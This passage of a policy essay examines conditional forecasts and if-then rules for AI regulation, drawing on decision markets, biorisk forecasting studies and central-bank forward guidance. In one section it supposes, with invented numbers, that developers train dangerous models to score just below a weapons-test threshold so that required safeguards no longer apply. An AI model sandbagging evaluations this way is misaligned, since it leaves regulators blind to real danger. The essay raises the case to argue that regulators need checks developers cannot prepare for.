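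An AI regulator may be unable to disclose everything it knows. Its confidential test results may describe how to attack a system or make a weapon. Publishing them could be dangerous, and letting officials trade on them for profit would be hard to defend to the public. Disclosure also doesn't stop people from designing proposals to exploit the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, which analyses markets that compare a proposal's effects on the value of a digital token, concludes that human reviewers have to screen out such proposals.

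Randomising some decisions removes the confounder without revealing anything, as it does in medical trials. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* describes a decision maker who rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Forecasts that apply only to that case are free of bias, because how dangerous the world is doesn't affect the coin. For the pause law, they would be 6.7% and 10.4%. But the chance of a double one is only 1 in 36, so the organisers would refund nearly all the bets, and few traders would tie up their money or do much research for such bets.

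Since adopting a bad policy at random is worse than dropping a good one, Hanson suggests a less harmful version in which the decision maker randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. A reader replied that the forecasts would have to apply specifically to the random rejections, and the pause-law example suggests that the reader was right. If 5% of the laws are struck down at random, the risk across all cases without the law rises only from 4.4% to 4.9%. The law still looks harmful, because the risk where it goes ahead is 15.7%. Among the random rejections alone, however, the risk without the law is 23.7%. Comparing this figure with the 15.7% is fair because the legislature wanted the law in both groups.

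Learning this would cause about 1.2 extra catastrophes per 1,000 worlds. A company testing two web pages readily accepts the losses from showing some visitors the worse one, but it is hard to imagine a legislature deciding at random whether to pass a law meant to prevent mass death.

Randomisation also addresses the separate problem that forecasters may lie to influence the decision. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two software developers seems likelier to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance, but an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. The market pays for improving a forecast, but only the forecast for the developer who is hired can be checked. An honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B, whose figure the expert did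 not change. By pretending that B has less than a 70% chance, the expert can get A hired and collect the reward for correcting A's figure.

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm had shown in 2010 that no scoring rule (a formula that pays forecasters according to their accuracy) can prevent this in a market whose operator always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any market in which some option has no chance of being chosen. In their proof, two experts disagree only about that option. Nobody will observe its results, so no payment can depend on which expert is right.

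They also found a remedy, in which the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the forecaster's payment by that chance. If an option has a 2% chance, a forecast about it earns 50 times the normal payment, but only 2% of the time, so the expected payment is the same as if the option were certain to be chosen. A forecaster who cares only about the money then has no reason to steer the decision.

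This requires the decision maker to sometimes take an option that looks worse and to risk very large payments. As the chance of taking that option approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who would hire the slower developer for the sake of a well-run market is "simply not credible".

Keeping forecasts secret from other forecasters may be a substitute for making the decision at random. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people submit their forecasts simultaneously, so none of them can be sure which decision will result. Under certain technical conditions, this uncertainty is enough to keep them honest even though the decision is not random. However, the forecasters cannot learn from each other, which is much of the point of a market.

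These payments don't help with a forecaster who has a stake in the decision itself, such as an employee whose company would have to delay a product. Boutilier (2012) shows that the guarantee of honesty weakens the less the decision maker knows about that stake.

These difficulties also affect regulators who never use a market. Under Abaluck's proposal, for example, a regulator would step in when AI systems forecast a high enough probability of disaster. If it always did so and its interventions worked, nobody could tell a correct warning from a false alarm. Dynomight advises treating conditional forecasts like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically. That seems right, and it means a regulator needs other evidence that a response works, such as an experiment showing that a safeguard blocks dangerous requests.

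### When people react to the rule

Even a correct estimate of P(Y|do(X)) assumes that everything else keeps working as before. That assumption often fails when people know about the policy and can adapt to it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, against the models governments used in the 1970s (Lucas, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, 1976).

Those models contained a trade-off in which higher inflation went with higher output and lower unemployment. Lucas explained the pattern by supposing that sellers see the price of their own product before they know what is happening to prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes the rise for stronger demand for that one product and produces more. In simplified form:

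output = normal output + *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. If inflation unexpectedly reaches 4% one year, output is 1% above normal. A government that sees this in the data may decide to hold inflation at 4% permanently. Once sellers expect 4%, inflation no longer exceeds expectations and output returns to normal. The old data were accurate, but they came from a period when nobody was trying to exploit the pattern. If policy also makes prices more erratic, *b* itself shrinks, because sellers learn that a higher price is usually weak evidence about demand for their own product.

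Lucas also argued that such changes can be too fast to ignore. When the government announces a tax surcharge as temporary, for example, people change their spending habits at once.

An if-then rule for AI invites the same reaction. Suppose that, before any rule exists, 100 out of 1,000 models score above some level on a test of weapons knowledge, and 40 of those are dangerous. Of the 900 that score below it, 9 are dangerous, or 1%. A regulator then announces that every model above that level must have expensive safeguards, and developers alter 50 of the high-scoring models so that they score just below it. (These numbers are invented too.)

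If the developers have only trained the models to do badly on the test, the 20 dangerous ones among those 50 are still dangerous, but the rule no longer requires safeguards for them. The share of models below the threshold that are dangerous rises from 1% to 3.1%. If the developers have instead removed the weapons knowledge, there are 20 fewer dangerous models, and the rule has succeeded without being applied to them. In both cases the regulator sees the number of high-scoring models fall from 100 to 50. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to examine some of the models below the threshold with a test that developers had not prepared for.

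Real indicators have the same weakness. The biosecurity experts' 1.5% forecast concerned a virology test whose result had no legal consequences at the time. If a law had required safeguards for any model that passed, a pass or a fail might have meant something different. A developer can stay below the EU's threshold for training computation by training an equally capable model more efficiently. Developers may also change what they report, since declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can be expensive.

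Yet Lucas's conclusion partly favours if-then rules. When policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the pattern only gradually, and nobody can predict how they will react. When a government announces a rule that people understand, economists have some hope of forecasting the reaction from how people behaved under earlier rules. Lucas wrote that policy makers who want to predict citizens' responses must "take the latter into their confidence". On this view, a published threshold is better than a regulator's unexplained discretion, even though it tells developers exactly what to avoid. But such forecasts need evidence from earlier rules, and if-then commitments for AI date only from about 2023.

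## How conditional forecasts are made and scored

Forecasters make most conditional forecasts about AI by using their judgement to answer carefully worded questions, while economists usually derive theirs from statistical models. A government that wants to rely on either kind of forecast needs some reason to think that kind tends to be right.

### Paired questions and their scores

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects conditional forecasts in pairs. Forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome (the "child" question) twice, once assuming that a condition (the "parent" question) is met and once assuming that it is not. In the example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing reaches a 5% market share, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, declines. Forecasters put the chance of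 a decline at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not.

Metaculus scores only one of the two forecasts. If Bing falls short, the site scores the 44% forecast like any other and voids the 56% forecast, much as a decision market refunds bets on the options not chosen.

A common scoring method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If Bing falls short, the 44% forecast scores (1 − 0.44)², or about 0.31, if Alphabet declines and 0.44², or about 0.19, if it does not. Someone who believes 44% therefore has an expected score of 0.246. Reporting 50% instead would raise the expected score to 0.250, and reporting 30% would raise it to 0.266. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

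Voiding preserves this property as long as the forecasters cannot influence the condition, but it weakens the reward for effort. Suppose an afternoon's research would improve a forecaster's expected score by 0.02 if the condition is met. If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, the research improves the expected score by only 0.001 overall, and a forecaster who wants a good score would do better to work on other questions.

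Rare outcomes make the problem worse. Someone who thinks an event has a 1.5% chance but carelessly reports 0.3% can expect to lose only 0.00014 points, even though the reported probability is one-fifth of their actual estimate.

Conditional questions have an advantage over dated ones when a forecast can change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then prevents the cases and a lower one lets them happen, so no single forecast can be correct, but a pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be. An alarming dated forecast about AI could likewise prove wrong because it prompted a government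 to prevent the predicted outcome.

Such a pair is still difficult to score because nobody can observe the branch that the officials did not choose. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual scoring rules do not generally lead to correct forecasts when the forecast helps determine which branch occurs.

### Checking that forecasts fit together

Some inconsistent forecasts can be caught before the outcome is known. By the law of total probability, P(Y) can never be lower than P(Y|X) × P(X). A forecaster who gives a disaster a 1% chance overall therefore cannot consistently give a new capability a 30% chance of arriving and the disaster a 5% chance if the capability arrives, since those two figures imply an overall chance of at least 1.5%. If a forecaster estimates the probability of Y both with and without X, the overall probability must lie between the two estimates. With a 10% chance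 of Bing reaching its target, Alphabet's overall chance of decline should be 45.2%.

McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers. The survey software they used prompted forecasters to revise any answers that broke the rule.

Researchers run similar checks on AI systems. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether a model's probability for P, multiplied by its probability for Q given P, equals its probability for both P and Q. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) is named after a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which anyone with incoherent probabilities can be led to accept. Some of its test questions are about the next day's returns on two assets, separately and jointly. A model's separate answers limit which joint answers are consistent with them.

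But passing the check is weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster who overstated P(Y) and both conditional probabilities by a factor of ten would still pass.

### Finding questions worth asking

The answers to many questions about AI would change few people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Conditional Trees trial from May 2022 to October 2023 to look for questions whose answers would change more. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that each raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. In this trial, the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

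McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability for the final outcome. They then thought of events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. They chose the best one, estimated how much it would change their forecast, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria, sometimes adjusting a threshold to keep the outcome uncertain. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the institute choose a shortlist for a survey that took about 20 minutes per question.

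The institute ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. If C is the event in the question and U is the final outcome, then:

value of information = P(C) × D(if C) + P(not C) × D(if not C)

D measures how far the new probability of U is from the old one. If the old probability is *p* and the new one is *q*, D is *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). The institute then divided the result by the highest possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen.

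For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. If that happened, the forecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By the formula, learning whether it happened would remove about 25% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction on average. Learning whether an event with a 40% chance happened would remove about 4% if the event only doubled the same 0.1% estimate.

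The method seemed to work, since nine of the 13 questions compared scored higher than all ten popular questions the institute had taken from forecasting platforms. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative on average. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then judge the world's response ineffective.

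But the ratings came from only seven or eight sceptical superforecasters, and nearly nine-tenths of the exclusion question's score came from the one person mentioned above. Value of information also measures what forecasters expect to learn, and their expectations may be wrong. An event with a high score can still be a poor trigger for policy, as with the top question, which could be answered only after a million people had died.

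### A condition that came true early

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk is a better test because one of its conditions came true almost immediately. The study's 46 experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

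The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* presents 13 scenarios in which AI has achieved a certain result by early 2026. For each scenario, participants estimated the risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 if it came true. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes this test as a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the generalist forecasters' answers were similar.

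Assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts estimated the risk at 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them. The safeguards included keeping models' weights private, measures against jailbreaks, and screening DNA orders. They also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline when the experts assumed that AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

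By the time o3 matched the virologists, years earlier than most participants had expected, AI had probably also met a second condition, which was strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

The mistake about timing is a reason to doubt the 1.5%. Experts who thought AI was at least five years from passing the test may have pictured a much more capable system than o3, one that could also guide a novice through hands-on lab work. If so, their 1.5% forecast was for that system, not for o3, even though o3 met the condition.

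A later survey supports the same conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the views of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, collected after o3 had passed the test. The median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. If forecasters in general had accepted the earlier conditional forecast, it should have been nearer 1.5%. A model passing the test seems to have alarmed people less than the earlier forecast implied it would. This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the samples were different and some respondents may not have known about o3's result.

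The survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows how many people in each group completed all three core tasks, next to the median forecasts.

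| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the 2028 risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

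AI that did very well on written virology questions gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift* found much the opposite for work done on a computer, where novices with AI beat trained experts on several benchmarks. But the laboratory trial was small. Its percentages amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other, and a rough calculation suggests it could not have ruled out even a doubling of the success rate. It also tested models that are now well over a year old.

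The 1.5% figure would be hard to verify. There will almost certainly be no such epidemic in 2028, whether the true risk is 1.5% or 0.3%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would need about 250 years without an epidemic before favouring the lower one by 20 to 1. An epidemic would favour the higher figure by only 5 to 1, and we would learn little about AI from it unless investigators could show that AI had contributed.

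The intermediate steps are easier to check. Researchers can test whether models that pass the virology test help novices in the laboratory, and whether safeguards block that help. Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts conditional on the results of repeating the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate of the 2028 risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A government could learn a good deal by paying for the repeat, even though the final forecast would still be unscored.

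### Scenarios, with and without probabilities

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause on leading AI development, tried to combine conditional forecasts with scenario planning. Their AI Pathways workshop began with four scenarios for 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society has chosen to stop AI development at roughly the level of GPT-5. In "Gatekeeper", an international body controls the only superintelligent system. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", companies build many powerful systems, people hand decisions over to them, and the population starts to fall for reasons no one fully understands. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct.

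About 20 forecasters and specialists identified developments that would push the world towards each story and forecast how policies would affect those developments. They forecast a 90% chance that AI agents would repeatedly improve the software that runs them if the US did not restrict how models could call on themselves, 67% if it did, and 60% if it also banned the open release of powerful models. They gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027, and both measures together only 5%. They put the chance of US limits on training computation by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% otherwise.

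These numbers deserve little weight, since only five or six people answered a typical question. Some are also hard to reconcile. The median estimate was that four developers would be at the forefront when transformative AI arrived, with an upper quartile of seven. Yet participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the forefront in 2030 at 51%, or 68% with limits on computation. These estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because the two questions concern different moments, but a coherence check should reveal the mismatch. For the dated forecasts, Metaculus reports a 15% chance of a US requirement to report large training runs by 2026, but an executive order imposed one in October 2023.

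The British government has used scenarios without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the office that advises ministers on science, describes several futures for stress-testing policy and states that they are not predictions. A department can test a draft plan against each future and fix whatever fails, without agreeing on which future is most likely. This suits officials who distrust probability estimates, and it may reveal a problem that no forecaster was asked about.

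A minister can't use a scenario to decide how much to spend on preparing for it, and nobody can score it. Detail also misleads, because each added event makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. Scenarios seem most useful for deciding which conditional questions to ask.

### Conditional forecasts from economic models

Economists can produce conditional forecasts from a statistical model, without asking anyone for a probability. They often use a vector autoregression, in which each variable, such as inflation or the interest rate, depends on recent values of all the variables plus a random shock. To impose a condition, they fix the future path of one variable and work out which shocks could produce it. They then run the equations with those shocks to forecast the other variables.

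Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha set out a standard method for forecasting when a variable is assumed to follow a given path in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (1999). Many combinations of shocks can produce the same path, so the method weights them by how likely they are and produces a range of outcomes. It also allows for uncertainty about the model's coefficients and accepts ranges as conditions, such as an interest rate that stays between 3% and 4%.

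As an invented example, suppose a model has only two kinds of shock. A unit of extra demand raises the interest rate by one point and inflation by half a point. A unit of extra strictness by the central bank also raises the rate by one point, but lowers inflation by half a point. Demand shocks have three times the variance of policy shocks. If an economist fixes the interest rate at one point above its usual forecast, the most likely explanation is 0.75 units of demand and 0.25 units of strictness, so the model predicts that inflation will also be above its usual forecast, by 0.25 points.

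That is a sensible forecast for an investor who sees rates rise, but a central bank considering an increase needs a different one. If the increase comes entirely from the bank's own decision, inflation will be 0.5 points lower. This is confounding again, and later methods deal with it by letting the economist choose which shocks drive the path. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (2021), by Juan Antolín-Díaz, Ivan Petrella and Juan Rubio-Ramírez, presents one such method.

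Economists can test these models on past data. They estimate a model on data up to some year, feed in the interest rates that followed, and compare the inflation it predicts with actual inflation. The condition is always met because the test uses interest rates that actually occurred, and each quarter adds another result. No such history exists for dangerous AI capabilities, so anyone who built a similar model of them would have to set the crucial coefficients by judgement.

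### How accurate conditional forecasts are

McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "we do not know whether people are accurate when making conditional forecasts." Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has done little to change that. The wet-lab trial showed that experts could badly misjudge how much AI would help novices, but nobody has yet been able to check the risk estimates that depend on the size of that effect.

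The main obstacle to scoring conditional forecasts is a shortage of results, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If a platform asks 100 questions whose conditions each have a 5% chance, it can expect to score about five. Suppose forecasters gave a 20% chance on each of those five and one of the outcomes happened. Their record would look perfect, but even if the true chance were 40%, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing one or no outcomes happen. To get 100 results, the platform would need about 2,000 questions. Some results are also very slow to arrive. Metaculus has hosted four conditional pairs from the Conditional Trees trial since August 2024, in a series that ends in 2100.

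The scored cases are also not a fair sample. When an unlikely condition comes true, other developments have usually surprised the forecasters too, as happened with the virology test. A good record on expected conditions may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on unexpected ones, which are often the reason for having an if-then policy.

When a question is unlikely to resolve in time to score the forecasts, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and co-authors, 2022) suggests reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' judgements. This gives them a reason to think carefully about a question that may never resolve. Reciprocal scoring can't expose a mistake that all the forecasters share, and most participants in the biological risk study made the same mistake about the virology test.

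AI forecasters are improving quickly on ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from Metaculus and elsewhere, ranks them above the public and below the best human forecasters. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers 173 bots and 297 questions about events in early 2026, the professionals still did better than the bots. These results don't show that AI is good at conditional forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), only one prompt made a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and it made the models' forecasts worse. A superforecaster had written that prompt to make models reason with conditional odds. The questions were ordinary, so the result concerns conditional reasoning as a technique.

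AI could help with the shortage of results, because a model can answer thousands of conditional questions for little money. Somebody would have to write questions whose conditions come true often and soon, such as whether the next model from a given company passes a given test. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a similar approach with people, who used conditional trees to forecast baseball games.

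## What central banks learned from conditional guidance

Central banks have much more experience than AI developers in announcing what they will do and under what conditions. A central bank steers the economy mainly through a short-term interest rate. A lower rate encourages people to borrow and spend, which tends to reduce unemployment and raise inflation. Anyone who takes out a mortgage or builds a factory cares about rates in later years too, so people respond to what they expect the bank to do. Forward guidance is what a central bank says publicly about its future interest rates.

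Guidance about future interest rates became important during the financial crisis. In December 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its rate to between 0% and 0.25% and could hardly cut it further. It could still try to persuade people that the rate would stay low.

### Forecasts and promises about interest rates

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of how the bank will probably respond. Odyssean guidance is a public promise, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to leave the ship when he heard the Sirens.

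Delphic and Odyssean guidance lead to different actions only when the bank's forecast turns out to be wrong. A bank's reaction function is the way it normally sets its rate in response to economic conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank sets a rate of 4% when unemployment is 5%, and lowers it by one point for each extra point of unemployment. Unemployment is now 9%, so the rate is zero, and the bank says it expects to keep it there for two years. A year later, unemployment has unexpectedly fallen to 7%. If the guidance was Delphic, the bank follows its reaction function and raises the rate to 2%. If it was Odyssean, the bank leaves the rate at zero.

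Real guidance is often ambiguous. In January 2012 the Fed said it expected exceptionally low rates until at least "late 2014". Campbell and colleagues point out that people could read this as a promise to keep loans cheap, which is good news for borrowers, or as a forecast that the economy would stay weak enough to need cheap loans, which is bad news. Before the crisis, when Fed statements led investors to expect higher rates, professional forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts, although higher rates normally increase unemployment. They had apparently concluded that the Fed knew something encouraging about the economy.

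Promises have a different weakness, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best to follow when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. A government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway.

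The main example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment that Lucas criticised. In an invented version, unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and half a percentage point lower for each point by which inflation exceeds them. The government measures total harm as the square of inflation plus 16 times unemployment.

| | Public expects 0% inflation | Public expects 4% inflation |
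|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | 0 + 16 × 5 = 80 | 0 + 16 × 7 = 112 |
| Government delivers 4% | 16 + 16 × 3 = 64 | 16 + 16 × 5 = 96 |

Whatever the public expects, the government does best by delivering 4% inflation. The public can work this out, so it expects 4%, and the harm is 96. If the government could bind itself to 0%, the harm would be 80. The government makes the best available choice each time, so the extra harm doesn't come from ignorance or short-sightedness.

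A promise of low rates creates the opposite temptation, to raise rates early. The bank wants people to spend now because they expect low rates and somewhat higher inflation during the recovery. Once the recovery arrives, people have already done that spending, and keeping the promise would only bring inflation the bank doesn't want. It would then prefer to break the promise, and people who foresee this will not believe it in the first place.

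Making a promise conditional does not remove the temptation to break it. Kydland and Prescott note that their argument also covers plans in which each decision depends on what policymakers observe. But a condition can limit that temptation. *Threshold-based forward guidance* analyses thresholds as a temporary way to get some of the benefit of an Odyssean promise while limiting how far the bank must act against its later preferences. A promise that lapses when unemployment falls to a set level is easier to believe than one that would hold through any boom.

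### The Federal Reserve moves from dates to thresholds

The Fed began with vague guidance, saying in 2008 that rates would be low "for some time". In August 2011 it said they would stay low until at least mid-2013. It moved that date to late 2014 in January 2012, and to mid-2015 in September 2012. Each time, the public had to guess whether the Fed expected a weaker economy or had decided to give the economy more support.

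The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) reviews studies in which dated guidance had some effect. Raskin found that the Fed's August 2011 announcement changed investors' view of its reaction function, but the January 2012 announcement had no statistically significant effect. Woodford found that investors never fully believed dated guidance. When the Bank of Canada said in April 2009 that it would hold its rate at 0.25% for over a year, subject to the outlook for inflation, market rates for ten to twelve months ahead stayed above 0.25%. Investors evidently thought that events might lead the bank to raise its rate sooner.

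Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed, one of Campbell's co-authors, had proposed instead that the Fed start raising its rate if unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The Federal Reserve (2012) adopted a version of this idea in December 2012, when unemployment was 7.7%. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, its projection for inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations were under control.

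Evans had proposed a trigger, meaning that crossing either line would have started rate increases. The Fed adopted thresholds that only permitted increases, and said it would also consider other information. It described the thresholds as consistent with the date it had given earlier. Interest rates barely moved on the day of the announcement, perhaps because investors learned little new about when the Fed would raise rates.

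Unemployment then fell close to 6.5% before the Fed wanted to raise rates. In December 2013 the Fed said that it would probably keep its rate near zero until "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014, shortly before that happened, it dropped the numerical thresholds. It first raised its rate in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%. The Fed kept its word, because it had never said it would raise rates at 6.5%. But anyone who had planned for higher rates at 6.5% would have been more than a year and a half too early.

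### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

The Bank of England made a similar announcement in August 2013. It said it intended not to raise Bank Rate, its main interest rate, above 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The latest figure at the time was 7.8%.

The Bank wanted an indicator of slack in the economy, meaning how much more people and firms could produce without pushing up inflation. It chose unemployment, because the figures come out monthly, rarely change much afterwards and have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. Statisticians revise growth in national output heavily. Their first estimates since 1993 showed annual growth rising above 3% on four occasions, and revisions removed two of these within six months. The data available in 2013 showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A rule based on output growth could have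 been triggered repeatedly at the wrong times.

The Bank also chose to make 7% a threshold that would only prompt a review, rather than a trigger, because no single indicator could summarise the economy. It acknowledged that a threshold might influence people less because it left them unsure what would follow.

The Bank of England badly misjudged when unemployment would reach 7%. In its *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), its rate-setters thought this was as likely to happen after their forecast period ended in 2016 as before. Outside forecasters were wrong too. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK government's official economic forecasts, still expected unemployment to reach 7% in the second quarter of 2015 when it published *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) that December. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, according to the Bank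 of England (2014).

Unemployment fell because almost half a million more people had found work since August, not because people had given up looking for jobs, which the Bank of England had warned could make the fall misleading. Output per worker had barely improved, so firms needed more staff to meet growing demand. In the Bank's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014), the rate-setters still concluded that the economy had slack worth 1% to 1.5% of national output. They now thought that unemployment could settle at 6% to 6.5% without causing inflation, many employees wanted longer hours, and wages were growing slowly. The unemployment figure was accurate, but a rate of 7% was not enough to justify raising interest rates.

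Before unemployment reached the threshold, the Bank replaced the threshold with guidance that it would try to use up the remaining slack over two to three years and that any rate increases would be gradual. The new guidance was closer to what the Bank cared about, but much harder for outsiders to check. Six months earlier, the Bank had rejected a measure of slack as its indicator, partly because nobody can observe slack directly.

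Bank Rate did not rise until November 2017, and that increase only reversed a cut from the previous year. A promise not to raise the rate before 2016 would have been a better guide to the Bank's behaviour than the unemployment threshold. That was partly luck, since weak inflation and wages kept rates low even though the Bank's unemployment forecast was wrong. Still, a condition is not necessarily a better guide than a date, because it protects a policy from errors about timing but not from errors about what the condition implies.

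City economists seem to have understood that 7% unemployment would not automatically trigger a rate increase. By late January 2014, those polled by Reuters expected unemployment to reach 7% about 18 months earlier than they had before, but expected the first rate increase only six months earlier.

### Override conditions

The Bank's promise had three override conditions, which it called knockouts. The guidance would lapse if the rate-setters thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%, if the public's medium-term inflation expectations drifted too far from the 2% target, or if the Bank's financial stability committee found that low rates posed a serious threat that other measures could not contain.

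These conditions protected the Bank from having to keep a harmful promise, and none of them was met. In February 2014 the Bank put the chance of inflation at or above 2.5% at about one in three, well below the 50% needed to trigger the inflation condition.

The knockouts, which could override the Bank of England's guidance, may have weakened its message. Short-term market rates rose after the announcement, although the Bank had wanted to prevent premature increases. In the Bank's *Minutes September 2013* (2013), its rate-setters suggested that good economic news and rising US rates were partly responsible. They also considered the possibility that investors had found the knockouts stricter, or the 7% unemployment threshold higher, than expected. Several overrides can make a promise unreliable even if each is unlikely to be used. If an investor thinks that each of three independent overrides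 has a 20% chance of ending a promise, the investor should give the promise only a 51% chance of surviving all three.

The Bank recognised a subtler fault in the inflation override, which relied on a forecast that depended on the Bank's own estimate of slack in the economy. If the Bank overestimated slack, it might set the unemployment threshold too low and also fail to forecast the inflation that should have triggered the override. The condition on the public's expectations was a better check because it used evidence from outside the Bank. An override offers much less protection when it relies on the same judgement as the rule it is meant to correct.

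### Whether the guidance worked

In surveys the Bank published in February 2014, between 75% and 90% of firms could pick out its guidance from a list. Nearly half expected low rates to last longer because of it, and most said it had made them more confident about the economy. Only about a fifth of households recognised it. About 15% of them felt more confident because of it, but 16% felt less so, possibly because savers disliked the prospect of low rates.

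Wieladek and Weale (2022), in *What are the Macroeconomic Effects of State-Dependent Forward Guidance?*, estimate that the guidance raised British output and prices by about 0.4%. Forecasts of future interest rates became less spread out after the announcement, and the researchers used this change to separate the effect of the guidance from other events. They call the effect modest, and it was roughly a tenth of the effect of the Bank's first programme of bond purchases. The estimate relies heavily on what happened in just two months, August 2013 and February 2014. (Weale was one of the rate-setters who issued the guidance.)

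There is no equally clean estimate for the United States, because the Fed announced its thresholds in the same statement as new bond purchases, and economists cannot easily separate their effects.

Comparisons across countries are less favourable to conditional guidance. In *How to signal the future path of interest rates?*, Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) studied several advanced economies during periods up to 2016 when interest rates were at or below 1%. They measured how much forecasters disagreed about interest rates a year ahead and how strongly two-year government bonds reacted to economic news. News should move these bonds less if investors are sure what a central bank will do.

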